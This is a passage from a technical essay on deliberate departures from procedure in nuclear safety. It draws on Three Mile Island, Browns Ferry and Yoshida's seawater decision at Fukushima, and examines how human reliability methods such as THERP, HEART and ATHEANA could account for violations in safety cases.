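In *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*, Peres, Smith and Sasangohar (2020) interviewed 20 men from other process industries on the US Gulf Coast. They recruited through a staffing agency because earlier studies had relied on companies that were already improving their procedures. Of the 17 men who answered, 12 said that most or all of their tasks had procedures and five said that very few did, with estimates from 5 to 100 per cent. More experienced workers were more likely to depart from procedures, and many departures followed pressure from an immediate supervisor. Peres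 and colleagues call the sample representative. That is too strong for 20 men from one region, but the sample includes men from workplaces that would probably not have invited researchers in.

Their earlier study of nine facilities is more worrying for a safety case because it found that the more often workers did a task, the less likely they were to use the procedure, however critical the task was. Hendricks, Kannan and Ahmed (2019) surveyed 174 workers, mainly in oil, gas and chemicals, and found that workers' views of procedure quality were central to the other attitudes measured.

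Embrey found that making procedures easier to read sometimes did little to increase their use. He proposes instead that operators and technical specialists compare the methods that different shifts use, agree on the one that best controls the risks, and make it the official procedure. The specialists are essential because changing a procedure to match practice can make an unsafe method official, as happened when JCO revised its manual to match what staff were doing and approved the buckets.

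### The case against Safety-II

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I has "very little or no resemblance" to safety engineering as practised for at least 70 years. Her criticism carries some weight because she worked with Hollnagel on an early book about resilience engineering. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, adds that since the mid-1960s specialists have used techniques that reveal gaps between planned and actual work. A nuclear analyst who walks through a task at the plant is already doing something similar.

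The objection holds for the engineers, but less well for the organisations that employ them. A technique for finding the gap between work as written and work as done helps only if somebody uses it. The auditors at Davis-Besse, for example, relied on the paperwork when they praised the cleaning of the reactor head.

Cooper also says that no peer-reviewed study shows whether Safety-II and similar approaches reduce accidents. Earlier that year, *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020) had argued that safety science as a whole was stagnating for lack of empirical progress, and that researchers should describe work before prescribing changes to it. On their account, weak evidence is a problem across the field and not only for Safety-II, but the studies Cooper asks for are still missing.

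Cooper's other main worry is that Safety-II gives workers too much freedom. He quotes Sidney Dekker, a writer with similar views to Hollnagel's, calling for "Safety Anarchists" who trust people more than process. Cooper contrasts deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide whether conditions are too dangerous, with evidence that formal safety arrangements halve the rate of fatal incidents. The comparison shows that formal arrangements can save lives at sea, but it does not test Safety-II, because nobody had introduced a Safety-II programme on the boats.

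Hollnagel and colleagues had already said in 2015 that they wanted to combine the two approaches and keep many existing methods, so the charge of anarchy fits Dekker better. Hollnagel and colleagues are more open to the charge of excusing non-compliance, because they ask readers not to interpret variability as "violations". Hollnagel and Clay-Williams offer a better formulation, which lets an investigator compare expected and actual work without insisting that either is right. The investigator can then find out why a crew skips a check before deciding whether the crew should be allowed to continue.

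### Estimating the wrong task

A human error probability applies to a defined task. Suppose the procedure at the invented plant sends two people to the valve, one to open it and the other to read its label. The first person picks the wrong valve 1 time in 100, and the second notices 9 of every 10 such mistakes:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

This gives the safety case's figure of 1 in 1,000. But if the second person usually stays behind to watch the other alarms, the chance of choosing the wrong valve is 1 in 100. If half the shifts send two people and half send one, the average is 0.0055, or about 1 in 180. Like a late start, sending one person raises *p* but not *q*, because the operators still intend to open the valve.

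Actual practice can also be safer than the procedure. Experienced operators might put a hand on the pipe to feel whether water is flowing, and so find a stuck valve that the written steps would not reveal. An analyst who has not watched the work cannot tell whether the reliability estimate is too high or too low.

ONR wants analysis to reflect real tasks, but a walk-through may not reveal them if the operators perform the written version for the visitor. The ILO Encyclopaedia prefers evidence that researchers collect during the work and without prompting, because people misremember what they did or tidy up their accounts afterwards. At the invented plant, an analyst could sit in the control room through several real alarms and count how many people leave for the valve. If only one ever goes, the 1 in 1,000 estimate is for the written task, not the one the operators perform.

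## When departing from procedure prevented something worse

Sometimes the written task is the wrong thing to do. Whether a departure is a failure depends on whether the rule fits the situation, meaning that following it would serve the purpose it was written for. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason distinguishes twelve kinds of rule-related behaviour, but the main distinction needs only four:

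| | The person follows the rule | The person departs from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule fits | Sound compliance: the pump has stopped, and the operator at the invented plant opens the valve at once. | Failure: the workers at Tokaimura pour a second batch into the wide tank. |
| The rule does not fit | Failure: workers on a burning oil platform gather at the official meeting point, which is in the path of a fireball. | Justified departure: divers on the same platform climb down instead and reach a rescue boat. |

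On the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, most of those who followed the emergency procedure died. James Reason calls this "mispliance", or mistaken compliance. He adds that there may also be no rule that covers the situation, so people have to improvise.

### Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which Forester and colleagues use as an example of a mistake, was also a case of harmful compliance. A relief valve had stuck open at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. Water was escaping, but the gauge showed the tank filling. The operators' training had taught them not to let it fill completely, because without a cushion of steam a small change in temperature can cause a large change in pressure. This is good advice when nothing is leaking, but the operators followed it during a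 leak and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core later melted. The core would probably have survived if they had left the pumps alone.

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of unit 1. The operators opened relief valves to lower the reactor's pressure, then supplied water with pumps from the ordinary steam circuit, which work only at lower pressures. This improvisation kept the core covered. Meanwhile, the local fire chief recommended using water on the fire, but staff were reluctant to put it on electrical cables and used carbon dioxide and dry chemicals instead. When they finally used water, they put the fire out within half an hour.

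### Yoshida and the seawater

The disobedience at Fukushima Daiichi was more deliberate. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the electrical power at the plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and unit 1 lost its cooling at about 15:37. At 17:12 the site head, Masao Yoshida, told staff to consider pumping in water with fire engines, which the accident plans did not provide for. According to the government inquiry's interim report, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, none of the site's emergency teams treated this as their job until about 02:00 the next morning, and no TEPCO employee there could operate a fire engine. Contractors agreed to help, although their contract did not cover the work and radiation was rising. By 14:53 on 12 March, the fire engines had pumped about 80 tonnes of fresh water and the supply had run out.

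Yoshida had already decided to use seawater next, with the approval of TEPCO's president. An explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses, and his staff had to start again. He then received conflicting instructions:

- At 17:55 the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, ordered TEPCO under the reactor regulation law to fill the reactor with seawater.
- At 19:04 the fire engines began pumping seawater.
- At about 19:25 Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO official at the Prime Minister's office, asked Yoshida to stop because discussions there were still going on.
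- Yoshida consulted TEPCO headquarters and Sakae Muto, an executive vice president. They told him that they had to suspend pumping until the Prime Minister approved it.

The Prime Minister, Naoto Kan, does not appear to have ordered a stop. He had asked whether seawater could restart the chain reaction, and the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission had told him not to worry too much about it. Takekuro had said there was no hurry to decide, since he thought the hoses would take another hour or two. News that pumping had begun reached officials in the basement but not the meeting on the fifth floor. The government inquiry called its account of this meeting tentative because it had not yet interviewed Kan.

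Yoshida did not know when he would be allowed to restart, and he expected the reactor to get steadily worse in the meantime. He called over the person in charge of pumping and told him, too quietly for the video link to pick up, that he was about to order a stop, "but do not stop it". He then gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear, and the pumping continued. Kan approved the use of seawater soon afterwards, and at about 20:20 Yoshida ordered his staff to resume.

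Yoshida probably did not break a safety rule. TEPCO explained in 2012 that the site head has authority over emergency measures and that headquarters is supposed to support him. The minister had also ordered the company to do what Yoshida was doing. Yoshida did disobey a decision by his superiors, but TEPCO later criticised that decision for putting an outside party's opinion ahead of the site head's judgement. TEPCO had a motive to blame the Prime Minister's office, but it was also criticising its own headquarters.

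### How much difference the water made

Some people criticised Yoshida for acting on his own, while others thought he had kept the crisis from getting worse, according to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011). TEPCO's later analyses suggest that his decision had little direct effect. In TEPCO's reconstruction, core damage at unit 1 began at about 18:50 on 11 March, a day before the seawater arrived.

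Much of the water also went to the wrong place. TEPCO's *Evaluation into the amounts of water injected to Unit 1* estimates that the fire engines pumped 32.4 cubic metres an hour that evening, of which only 10.8 reached the reactor. The rest flowed through side pipes into a condenser and a storage tank. If Yoshida had really stopped pumping from 19:25 to 20:20, the reactor would have lost:

10.8 × 55/60 = 9.9 cubic metres

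Even this estimate may be too high. It assumes that the fire engines pumped at 1 megapascal, but two readings from the following morning were 0.46 and 0.65. Pumping also stopped from 21:45 to 23:50 that evening, more than twice as long as the pause Yoshida had refused to make.

The decision was still reasonable, because Yoshida did not know about the losses through the side pipes and could not count on getting approval within the hour. The earlier delay probably mattered more. The reactor had gone more than 14 hours without a steady supply of water, partly because the site and headquarters wrongly believed a cooling system was working. The government inquiry thought an earlier start might have slowed the damage to the core, though it warned against a hasty conclusion.

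### What the law allows

A US federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows a nuclear plant in an emergency to depart from its technical specifications, which resemble UK operating rules, without first asking the NRC. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* sets out the conditions in a parallel rule for plants licensed under a newer part of the code. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and it is allowed only when no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent", so operators need not search for every lawful alternative before acting.

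Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank that can approve one. A junior operator therefore has to convince a senior operator, who is likely to be close at hand, even at night. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the plant must report a departure from its technical specifications to the NRC within an hour.

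The NRC treats non-emergency cases differently. Sometimes keeping to the licence would force a plant to shut down with no benefit to safety. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes how the agency, rather than control room staff, may then decide not to enforce the requirement.

None of this would have settled Yoshida's dispute. The American rule covers departures from a licence, whereas he was disobeying his own company.

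The UK relies more on preparing emergency procedures. Its licence conditions require operators to comply with operating rules at all times and to follow written instructions for any work that may affect safety. A separate condition covers emergency arrangements. ONR expects it to be clear when staff should switch to the emergency procedures, because they may lose valuable time if they are unwilling to accept how bad things have become. It suggests basing these procedures on the plant's symptoms and keeping them short, because explanations may hinder staff.

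Good emergency procedures reduce the need to improvise, but they can fail along with the equipment they depend on. At Fukushima, the procedure for releasing pressure from the containment assumed that staff could operate the valves from the control room. When the power failed, they had to use drawings to work out which valves they could open by hand. In Britain, the conditions on operating rules and instructions contain no clause like 50.54(x) that an operator in that position could cite.

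### Why successes are weak evidence for discretion

People remember an improvisation that works as good judgement, but investigators may list one that fails as an error or a violation. A collection of famous successes is therefore poor evidence of how often people are right to depart from a rule. Reason says that in military history the outcome of the battle usually determines whether a departure was correct. He partly does the same, classing an improvisation as correct if it turned out well. Elsewhere in the chapter he uses a better test, which is how accurately the person perceived the danger. His impression is that even the best trouble-shooters get it right only about half the time.

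One improvisation at Fukushima failed. On the night after Yoshida's decision, an emergency pump supplying unit 3 was running below its normal speed range, and the crew feared it would break down. At about 02:42 on 13 March they stopped it, planning to open a relief valve and switch to a lower-pressure fire pump. The valve did not open, and it took about an hour for the whole site command to find out.

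Critics said the crew should have expected the electricity for the valve to run out. TEPCO replied that the valve's indicator light was on and that the valve needed only 8.5 watts, while the system they had just stopped had been running a 5,600-watt oil pump. The crew could reasonably expect the valve to open, though they would have been wiser to test it before stopping the system. Stopping the system may also have done less harm than it seemed, because TEPCO later thought that the flow into the reactor might already have fallen, according to The Japan Times' *Water from fire trucks didn't reach Fukushima No. 1 reactor cores* (2013).

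There is another difficulty, which a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a procedure is right in 95 emergencies out of 100. An able operator recognises four of the five cases in which it is wrong, but also distrusts it in one in ten of the cases in which it is right:

5 × 0.8 = 4 justified departures

95 × 0.1 = 9.5 unjustified departures

Fewer than a third of this operator's departures are justified. Always following the procedure would lead to 5 wrong actions, whereas using discretion leads to 10.5, including following the one bad rule that the operator fails to recognise. Discretion is still better if following a bad rule does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as breaking a good one, as it obviously did on Piper Alpha.

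Requiring a senior operator's approval could also change the result. If it reduced unjustified departures from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 without preventing any justified ones, the total number of wrong actions would fall to 2.9. This is a good argument for 50.54(y), but only if the senior operator notices what the first person missed. At Three Mile Island, several people in the control room had the same misunderstanding.

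### Judging a departure before the outcome is known

A fairer test uses criteria that people agree on in advance and can apply to what the person knew at the time. The American rule supplies the first two criteria in this table and part of the third. Reversibility matters because a person who departs from a rule may well be wrong, and openness matters because other people need to know what is happening.

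| Criterion | Yoshida's seawater | The wide tank at Tokaimura |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm: waiting would be dangerous | Met: the reactor needed water. | Not met: the workers wanted to finish a job more easily. |
| No compliant option: nothing within the rules would protect people as well | Partly met: headquarters had refused, but he could have objected openly. | Not met: the approved method was slower but safe. |
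| Competence: the person understands the hazard and has the authority to act | Mostly met: he was in charge of emergency measures, though he had misjudged unit 1's cooling the day before. | Not met: the workers did not understand criticality. |
| Reversibility: the person can undo the action if it proves wrong | Mostly met: he could stop the pumps, but not remove the salt. | Not met: nobody could undo the burst of radiation. |
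| Openness: the person tells those affected, and reports it promptly | Not met: he deceived headquarters and most of his own staff. | Not met: JCO kept its changes from the regulator. |

The criteria will not settle every case. Someone facing an immediate disaster may have to do something irreversible, which should require stronger evidence that waiting would be worse. They may also not have time to tell others first, although reporting the departure afterward is better than not reporting it.

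Yoshida's secrecy is the hardest part of his decision to defend. Headquarters thought the reactor was getting no water and could have made other decisions on that basis. If Kan's advisers had discovered a real danger in using seawater, only a few people at the site would have known there was still pumping to stop. Yoshida may have feared that an open refusal would lead to a longer argument or a firmer order. But the minister's order and his own authority supported him, and once Kan had approved the seawater, secrecy no longer protected the reactor. Until late May, when it questioned Yoshida, TEPCO kept saying that pumping had stopped. According to the news report *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, Muto said Yoshida now wanted to report the facts so that other countries could learn from them.

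## Deliberate departures in human reliability analysis

An analyst who estimates a human error probability (HEP) has to allow for both reasonable departures, like Yoshida's, and disastrous ones, like the one at Tokaimura. In either case the person does something other than what the safety case describes. The standard methods make this difficult because their designers set out to predict errors and gave analysts few ways to include the chance that someone deliberately departs from procedure.

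### How analysts arrive at a number

The oldest method still in wide use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes the procedure. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, takes a nominal error probability for each step from the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for performance shaping factors and dependence. The analyst then adds the probabilities of all the paths through an event tree that end in failure. At the invented plant, the operator might overlook the alarm (0.0003), choose the wrong valve (0.0004) or fail to open it fully (0.0003). A simple sum is close enough when the probabilities are 0.01 or less, and here it is 0.001.

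Swain and Guttmann exclude malicious acts and assume that staff do what they believe is best for the plant. They accept that staff may depart from a procedure on purpose because they think their own way is safer, cheaper or quicker. One of their tables gives probabilities that staff will not use a written procedure: 0.005 for operating procedures in abnormal conditions, 0.01 in normal conditions, 0.05 for tests and calibration, and 0.3 for maintenance. These are among the few published figures that come close to a violation rate. But they rest largely on judgement and do not distinguish forgetting the procedure from ignoring it. A person who works without the procedure may also still do the job correctly.

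HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. The analyst picks the generic task that best matches the real one, which supplies a nominal probability, and then chooses from a list of adverse conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies:

HEP = nominal probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1]

Each further condition adds another bracket to the multiplication. The list includes "an incentive to use other more dangerous procedures", which has a maximum effect of 2. HEART's nominal value for changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking, is 0.003. If the reserve water would spoil the contents of the tank, an analyst might judge that half of the full incentive applies:

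0.003 × [(2 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.0045

So HEART accounts for motive but gives it little weight. At its maximum effect, the incentive raises the estimate only to 0.006, whereas complete unfamiliarity with the task, which has a maximum effect of 17, would raise it to 0.051.

The multiplication is a more serious problem, because it ties the effect of the motive to the rate of honest errors. Suppose better labels and training justify a nominal value of 0.0004. The full incentive then adds only 0.0004 to the estimate, instead of 0.003. But better labels don't reduce an operator's wish to save the contents of the tank.

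Analysts can get a larger effect by adding related conditions. *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) lists an example from the 1994 safety analysis for Sizewell B, a British reactor. The analysts considered whether operators might wrongly stop an emergency cooling method that involves pumping water in and letting steam out through relief valves. They started from a probability of 0.003, adjusted for unfamiliarity and conflicting objectives, and reached 0.02.

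SPAR-H is a simplified method that the NRC developed, partly from HEART. It starts with error probabilities of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, and the analyst multiplies these by eight factors. None of these covers a decision to depart from procedure. The nearest is "work processes", which covers management and safety culture. As with HEART, the analyst uses it to scale up an error rate. A poor rating multiplies the probability for an action by five, which would raise the claim for the valve to 0.005.

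Some other methods estimate the chance of failure mainly from the time available. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* warns that such a method is unsuitable, by itself, for finding out why people fail. It would be particularly misleading at the invented plant, because the analyst would credit the operator with nineteen spare minutes that the operator may be using up on purpose.

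### Errors of commission

Analysts have worried much more about a related problem, the error of commission. This is a wrong or unneeded action that makes matters worse, such as stopping emergency pumps that should be running, whereas an error of omission is a failure to take a required action. Probabilistic safety analyses (PSAs) often include errors of commission that happen before a fault or cause one, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after a test, but they usually leave out those made by operators responding to a fault.

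NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) explains why omissions are easier to list than commissions, or wrong actions. An analyst can go through the emergency procedures and ask what happens if the crew leaves out each required action, but nobody has a similar list of wrong actions. Suppose a procedure contains 20 required actions and the control room has 500 controls. There are 20 possible omissions, but if an operator could misuse any control at any of the 20 stages, there are 10,000 possible commissions before counting combinations.

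After identifying an error of commission, the analyst may need to add new branches to the event tree, because a wrong action can change the course of the accident. Reer points out that the analyst must also know why a person would take that action. Many factors can affect a decision, and which ones matter depends heavily on the situation.

The NRC nevertheless recommends that new analyses include errors of commission that could be important, because methods of finding them have improved and regulatory requirements may make addressing them more important. It also notes that such errors have occurred in serious accidents. The conditions that lead to them may be rare, but once those conditions exist, the wrong action can be very likely, as when the Three Mile Island operators cut back the emergency pumps. The NRC says analysts should at least check that a plant change does not create such conditions.

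Practice has been slow to follow. In *Errors of Commission in HRA*, He, Andersson and colleagues (2018) report a survey of plants and technical organisations, carried out for a group of Nordic nuclear companies and the Swedish regulator. Of the 17 organisations that answered a question about errors of commission after a fault, four explicitly modelled the errors and their consequences. Seven allowed for the errors in their probabilities, though it was unclear whether they had considered the consequences, and six left them out. Twelve of 18 organisations said their current treatment of these errors should or could be better.

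Official requirements on errors of commission varied in 2018. The main American PSA standard and the Swedish and Finnish rules did not specifically mention them. The IAEA advised analysts to identify the significant ones. Switzerland required analysts to state whether they had identified any such errors and, if so, to discuss the consequences and possible countermeasures.

### Why a search for commissions misses violations

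Even a complete list of commissions would cover only some violations. Whether somebody acted or failed to act is one question, and whether they meant to depart from the procedure is another:

| | Unintended departure | Deliberate departure |
|---|---|---|
| Required action left undone | The operator forgets to open the valve. | The operator waits to see whether the alarm clears. |
| Wrong action taken | The operator misreads a gauge and shuts the valve too soon. | The operator knows the tank needs more water but shuts the valve early to save its contents. |

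Three Mile Island involved an act of commission that was not a deliberate departure from procedure. The use of the wide tank at Tokaimura was also an act of commission, but it was deliberate. At Davis-Besse, staff knowingly restarted the reactor without finishing the cleaning. That was a deliberate omission, so a search for acts of commission would not find it.

He et al. follow James Reason in treating violations as a separate class, and they attribute errors of commission to slips and mistakes. Under that definition, analysts could find every error of commission without considering any violations.

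The NRC's guide gives two premises for the search. The first is that operators behave rationally, which the guide explains as "no sabotage". This does not exclude violations, because a violator can be rational. For example, the repairman at the Dutch coke factory who left his fire hoses behind had weighed the effort against the chance of being seen. The second premise is that the crew choose procedures according to what the plant's instruments indicate. This premise directs the search towards misleading instruments and unsuitable procedures, and away from crews who understand both and still do something else.

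Elsewhere the guide comes closer to addressing deliberate departures, when it advises analysts to talk through the procedures with operators, who may admit they are reluctant to follow them. For example, operators may be unwilling to restart the reactor coolant pumps because they expect damage. An analyst who hears this has found a likely departure before it happens. The guide also considers a human error probability of 0.5 or even 1 reasonable if a scenario is confusing, operators rarely train for it, they may hesitate, and only an aggressive crew would finish in time.

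### ATHEANA and the search for a dangerous context

The NRC sponsored a method called ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, largely to deal with errors of commission. Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors that makes an unsafe act likely. NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) sets out eight steps, which might go as follows at the invented plant:

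1. Define the question: how often does the liquid boil because of something the operator does or fails to do?
2. Set the scope, such as which faults to include.
3. Describe the base case. The pump stops, the alarm sounds, the instruments agree, and the operator opens the valve.
4. Define the failure and the unsafe acts that could cause it. The operator might leave the valve shut, or open it and shut it again too soon.
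5. Look for weaknesses in what operators know and expect, including informal rules such as "give the alarm five minutes".
6. Search for deviations from the base case that would expose those weaknesses. The pump might fail intermittently, for example, so that the alarm clears and then returns.
7. Add complicating factors, such as a broken thermometer.
8. Consider what could make the operator notice the problem in time to recover.

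The analyst then multiplies the probability of the context by the probability of the unsafe act in that context, and by the probability that nobody corrects it. Suppose one pump failure in ten is intermittent, operators wait too long in three of ten such cases, and nobody corrects them in one of five:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006

This context alone produces six times the failure probability that the licensee claimed.

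Analysts can include violations in the fifth step, since an informal rule may contradict the written one. But in the sixth step they look for unusual plant conditions, and many violations don't require them. For example, operators who have heard six false alarms in a month may wait even when the pump stops cleanly and every instrument works.

Reer calls ATHEANA a milestone. He argues that older methods rely on a single ordinary context, with working instruments and adequate procedures, so it is uncertain whether their estimates cover the bad cases. His review includes several estimates of the chance that operators wrongly stop emergency water injection after a leak of reactor coolant:

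| Analysis | Situation | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| French PSAs of 1990, from simulator data and mainly THERP | Loss of coolant | 0.000054 |
| Swiss pilot study, from THERP | Loss of coolant | 0.000064 |
| ATHEANA example | Small leak from a broken pipe or vessel | 0.01 |
| ATHEANA example | Small leak through a safety valve that has stuck open | 0.1 |

The ATHEANA figures are between about 150 and 1,900 times higher than the others. Some of the difference arises because the French and Swiss teams allowed for the chance that further instruments or colleagues would lead to a correction, while the ATHEANA analysts gave no credit for this at the same stage. The rest is hard to dismiss, because the operators at Three Mile Island made this mistake during a leak through a stuck-open relief valve.

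Another ATHEANA example shows how small an estimate can become when the context requires an equipment failure. The analysts asked whether operators might cut back the cooling water to the steam generators because they feared cooling the reactor too much. They gave this concern a probability of 0.1, but also required several water-level indicators to fail within the first half hour, which they gave a probability of 1 in a million. They put the chance of the unsafe act in that context at 0.5, so the overall estimate was 1 in 20 million. If the concern alone were enough to make some crews cut back the water, that estimate would be far too low.

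ATHEANA's numbers are also hard to check because they rely heavily on expert judgement. He and colleagues warn that another group of experts might give very different answers. In an international comparison, the ATHEANA team's descriptions of how crews would fail matched what happened in most of the more challenging simulator tests. An analyst may therefore have more reason to trust ATHEANA's account of a failure than its estimate of the probability. Bell and Holroyd reported in 2009 that ATHEANA and other methods of its generation still lacked empirical validation.

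CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment), a Swiss method, is one of two alternatives that make the search more manageable. The analyst starts with the actions that procedures require in some situation, then looks for other situations in which the same action would wrongly seem necessary. This suits cases where an operator honestly misreads the situation, but it would not find cases where the operator knows the action is wrong.

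The British company EDF Energy tried a simpler approach, marking every point in a task where the operator has to make a decision. In a trial on a new safety case claim, the company found errors of commission this way without much extra work. The same list of decision points could help with violations if the analyst also asked what the operator would gain at each point by departing from the procedure.

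### Newer methods

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a single method for the agency, or for guidance on which method to use when, which led to a family of methods called IDHEAS. The general version, the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), divides human performance into detecting information, understanding it, making a decision, carrying out the action and coordinating with other teams. A violation fits most naturally under making a decision, but the NRC says that how to treat errors of commission needs further research.

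An earlier IDHEAS method, for internal events while a reactor is at power, comes closer to covering the operator who waits. One of its failure modes is "delay implementation", in which the crew know what to do but put it off for too long. Analysts consider whether the crew are reluctant to act, whether they have an alternative, and whether they might misjudge how much time they have. This covers one important kind of departure, but not departures in general.

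Specialists who compare methods have not asked for much more. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) convened experts to judge twelve methods. Its report, *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015), lists twenty desirable attributes, and none of the headings mentions violations. The closest is "consideration of organisational issues", which includes safety culture. The experts rated this attribute "desirable", below "highly desirable" and "essential". They also considered it unresolved how to measure culture and relate the measurements to reliability.

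### Adding violations to the estimate

The algebra for the invented plant can be extended to include departures that do not always end in failure. Earlier, *q* was the chance that an operator decides not to open the valve in time, so every such decision counted as a failure. Many departures are milder than that. Let *v* be the chance that the operator deliberately departs from the procedure in any way, and from here on let *q* be the chance that the action fails once the operator has departed. As before, *p* is the chance of failure for an operator who is following the procedure. Then:

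Failure chance = (1 − *v*) × *p* + *v* × *q*

As an illustration, take the claimed *p* of 0.001 and suppose that operators depart from the procedure on 2 per cent of alarms. Half of those departures end with the water arriving too late:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00098 + 0.01 = 0.011

The true failure rate is eleven times the claimed rate, and violations account for about nine tenths of the failures. If every departure were harmless, *q* would be zero and violations would slightly lower the failure rate. The same formula can therefore cover departures that are safer than the procedure.

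The effect depends on how much reliability the licensee claims. The next table keeps *v* at 0.02 and *q* at 0.5 and varies *p* over the range the NRC regards as typical for actions after a fault:

| Claimed failure chance | With violations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2 times |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 101 times |

With these values no improvement in training or equipment can bring the failure chance below 0.01 unless it also changes *v* or *q*.

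The effect is larger still when a safety case relies on two people. Suppose the operator and the supervisor each have a separate way to supply the reserve water, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in a million. Now suppose that both want to save the contents of the tank. On 2 per cent of alarms this shared motive leads both to depart from the procedure, and each then has an even chance of failing:

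0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.000001 + 0.005 = 0.005

The joint failure chance is about 5,000 times the claim. If the two people departed independently, for separate reasons, the chance would be only 0.011², or about 0.00012. Most of the excess over the claim comes from both people having the same reason to depart at the same time.

The usual correction for dependence would not reveal this. It raises the chance that the supervisor fails once the operator has failed, but it leaves the operator's chance of failing at 0.001. Even if the supervisor always failed when the operator did, the probability that both fail could not exceed 0.001, which is a fifth of the result above. Analysts would have to correct the individual estimates as well.

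A high enough minimum on the estimated probability of human failure would account for violations. For early, deliberately cautious estimates, the NRC recommends that the joint probability of several human failures after a fault should generally be no lower than 0.05. But analysts are supposed to replace this temporary value with a detailed estimate for any action that matters much to the result, which could remove the only allowance for violations.

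### Whether to put a number on violations

There is a good case against trying to estimate *v*. People conceal violations, so incident reports give a poor count of them. An operator who is being watched will probably go straight to the valve. One site may have constant false alarms and another none, so a figure from the first could be badly wrong for the second. Even at one site, the rate can drift over the years. Staff or managers may also read a figure of 2 per cent in a safety case as permission.

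Swain and Guttmann's value of 0.3 implies that staff use written procedures in 70 per cent of maintenance work. In David Embrey's survey, the figure was 10 per cent for routine tasks, which Reason reports as maintenance. Neither figure measures violations, but an analyst would get very different results depending on which one they used.

Few researchers have tried to estimate deliberate departures directly. One method, INTENT, focuses on errors of intention, but Bell and Holroyd found little evidence that anyone used it. These errors also include mistaken plans, so estimating them would not give an estimate of *v*. The nearest case in Reer's review is a model from the Finnish plant Loviisa for wrong actions after a correct diagnosis. The analysts there estimated a probability of 0.4 for one such action, partly because no emergency procedure covered the situation, which also means the action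 was hardly a violation.

However, leaving violations out amounts to estimating *v* as zero. That is almost certainly too low, and the error makes the plant look safer than it is. Analysts already accept wide uncertainty in other estimates. The NRC mentions HEPs whose upper bound is 10 to 100 times the lower bound, or more, and recommends testing how extreme values would affect the result. An estimate that the violation rate is between 0.002 and 0.05 would be no less precise than these HEPs.

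Analysts can also avoid guessing *v* by working backwards from the result they need. Suppose the licensee of the invented plant must show that the liquid boils no more than once in 10,000 years. The pump stops once in 100 years, so the reserve cooling may fail at most 1 time in 100. The alarm and the valve use up 0.0003 of this, which leaves 0.0097 for the operator. With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.5:

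*v* = (0.0097 − 0.001) / (0.5 − 0.001) = 0.017

The plant meets its target if operators depart from the procedure on fewer than about 1 alarm in 57. This threshold is easier to discuss than an estimate of *v*, because the licensee can ask whether it has any evidence that departures are that rare. If experienced operators say that everybody waits a few minutes after an alarm, the licensee has no such evidence. The analyst should then find out how long they wait, since *q* may be much lower than 0.5 for a short wait.

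Collecting the evidence might be practical. If a computer timed every response, as it could to detect drift, about 170 responses without a departure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 57. At six false alarms a month, that would take a little over two years. An operator who knew about the computer might respond faster, so the result would apply only while the recording continued. It would also be weak evidence about a real emergency, in which an operator may have different reasons to depart from the procedure. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 with *q* at 0.5, violations double the failure chance once *v* reaches 0.0002. To rule out that rate, the licensee would need about 15,000 responses without a departure, or more than 200 years of alarms.

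## What UK assessors expect a safety case to say about violations

ONR expects licensees to look for violations but does not ask them to estimate how often violations happen. Its guide to human reliability analysis (issue 6, December 2022, next major review due December 2027) is for inspectors and leaves licensees free to choose their methods. The guide divides the analysis into a qualitative part, in which analysts describe how a task could fail, and a quantitative part, in which they calculate probabilities. Nearly all the advice on violations is in the qualitative part.

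### Error and violation analysis

Once analysts have broken a task into steps, ONR expects them to find every reasonably foreseeable way an error or violation could stop a safety function from working. They should trace how each error or violation would affect the rest of the fault sequence and show how the equipment or the organisation would correct it. The licensee should make any reasonably practicable change that would reduce the chance of a violation or the harm it does.

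For the invented plant, the result might look like this:

| Foreseeable violation | Reason to expect it | Effect | Recovery or design change |
|---|---|---|---|
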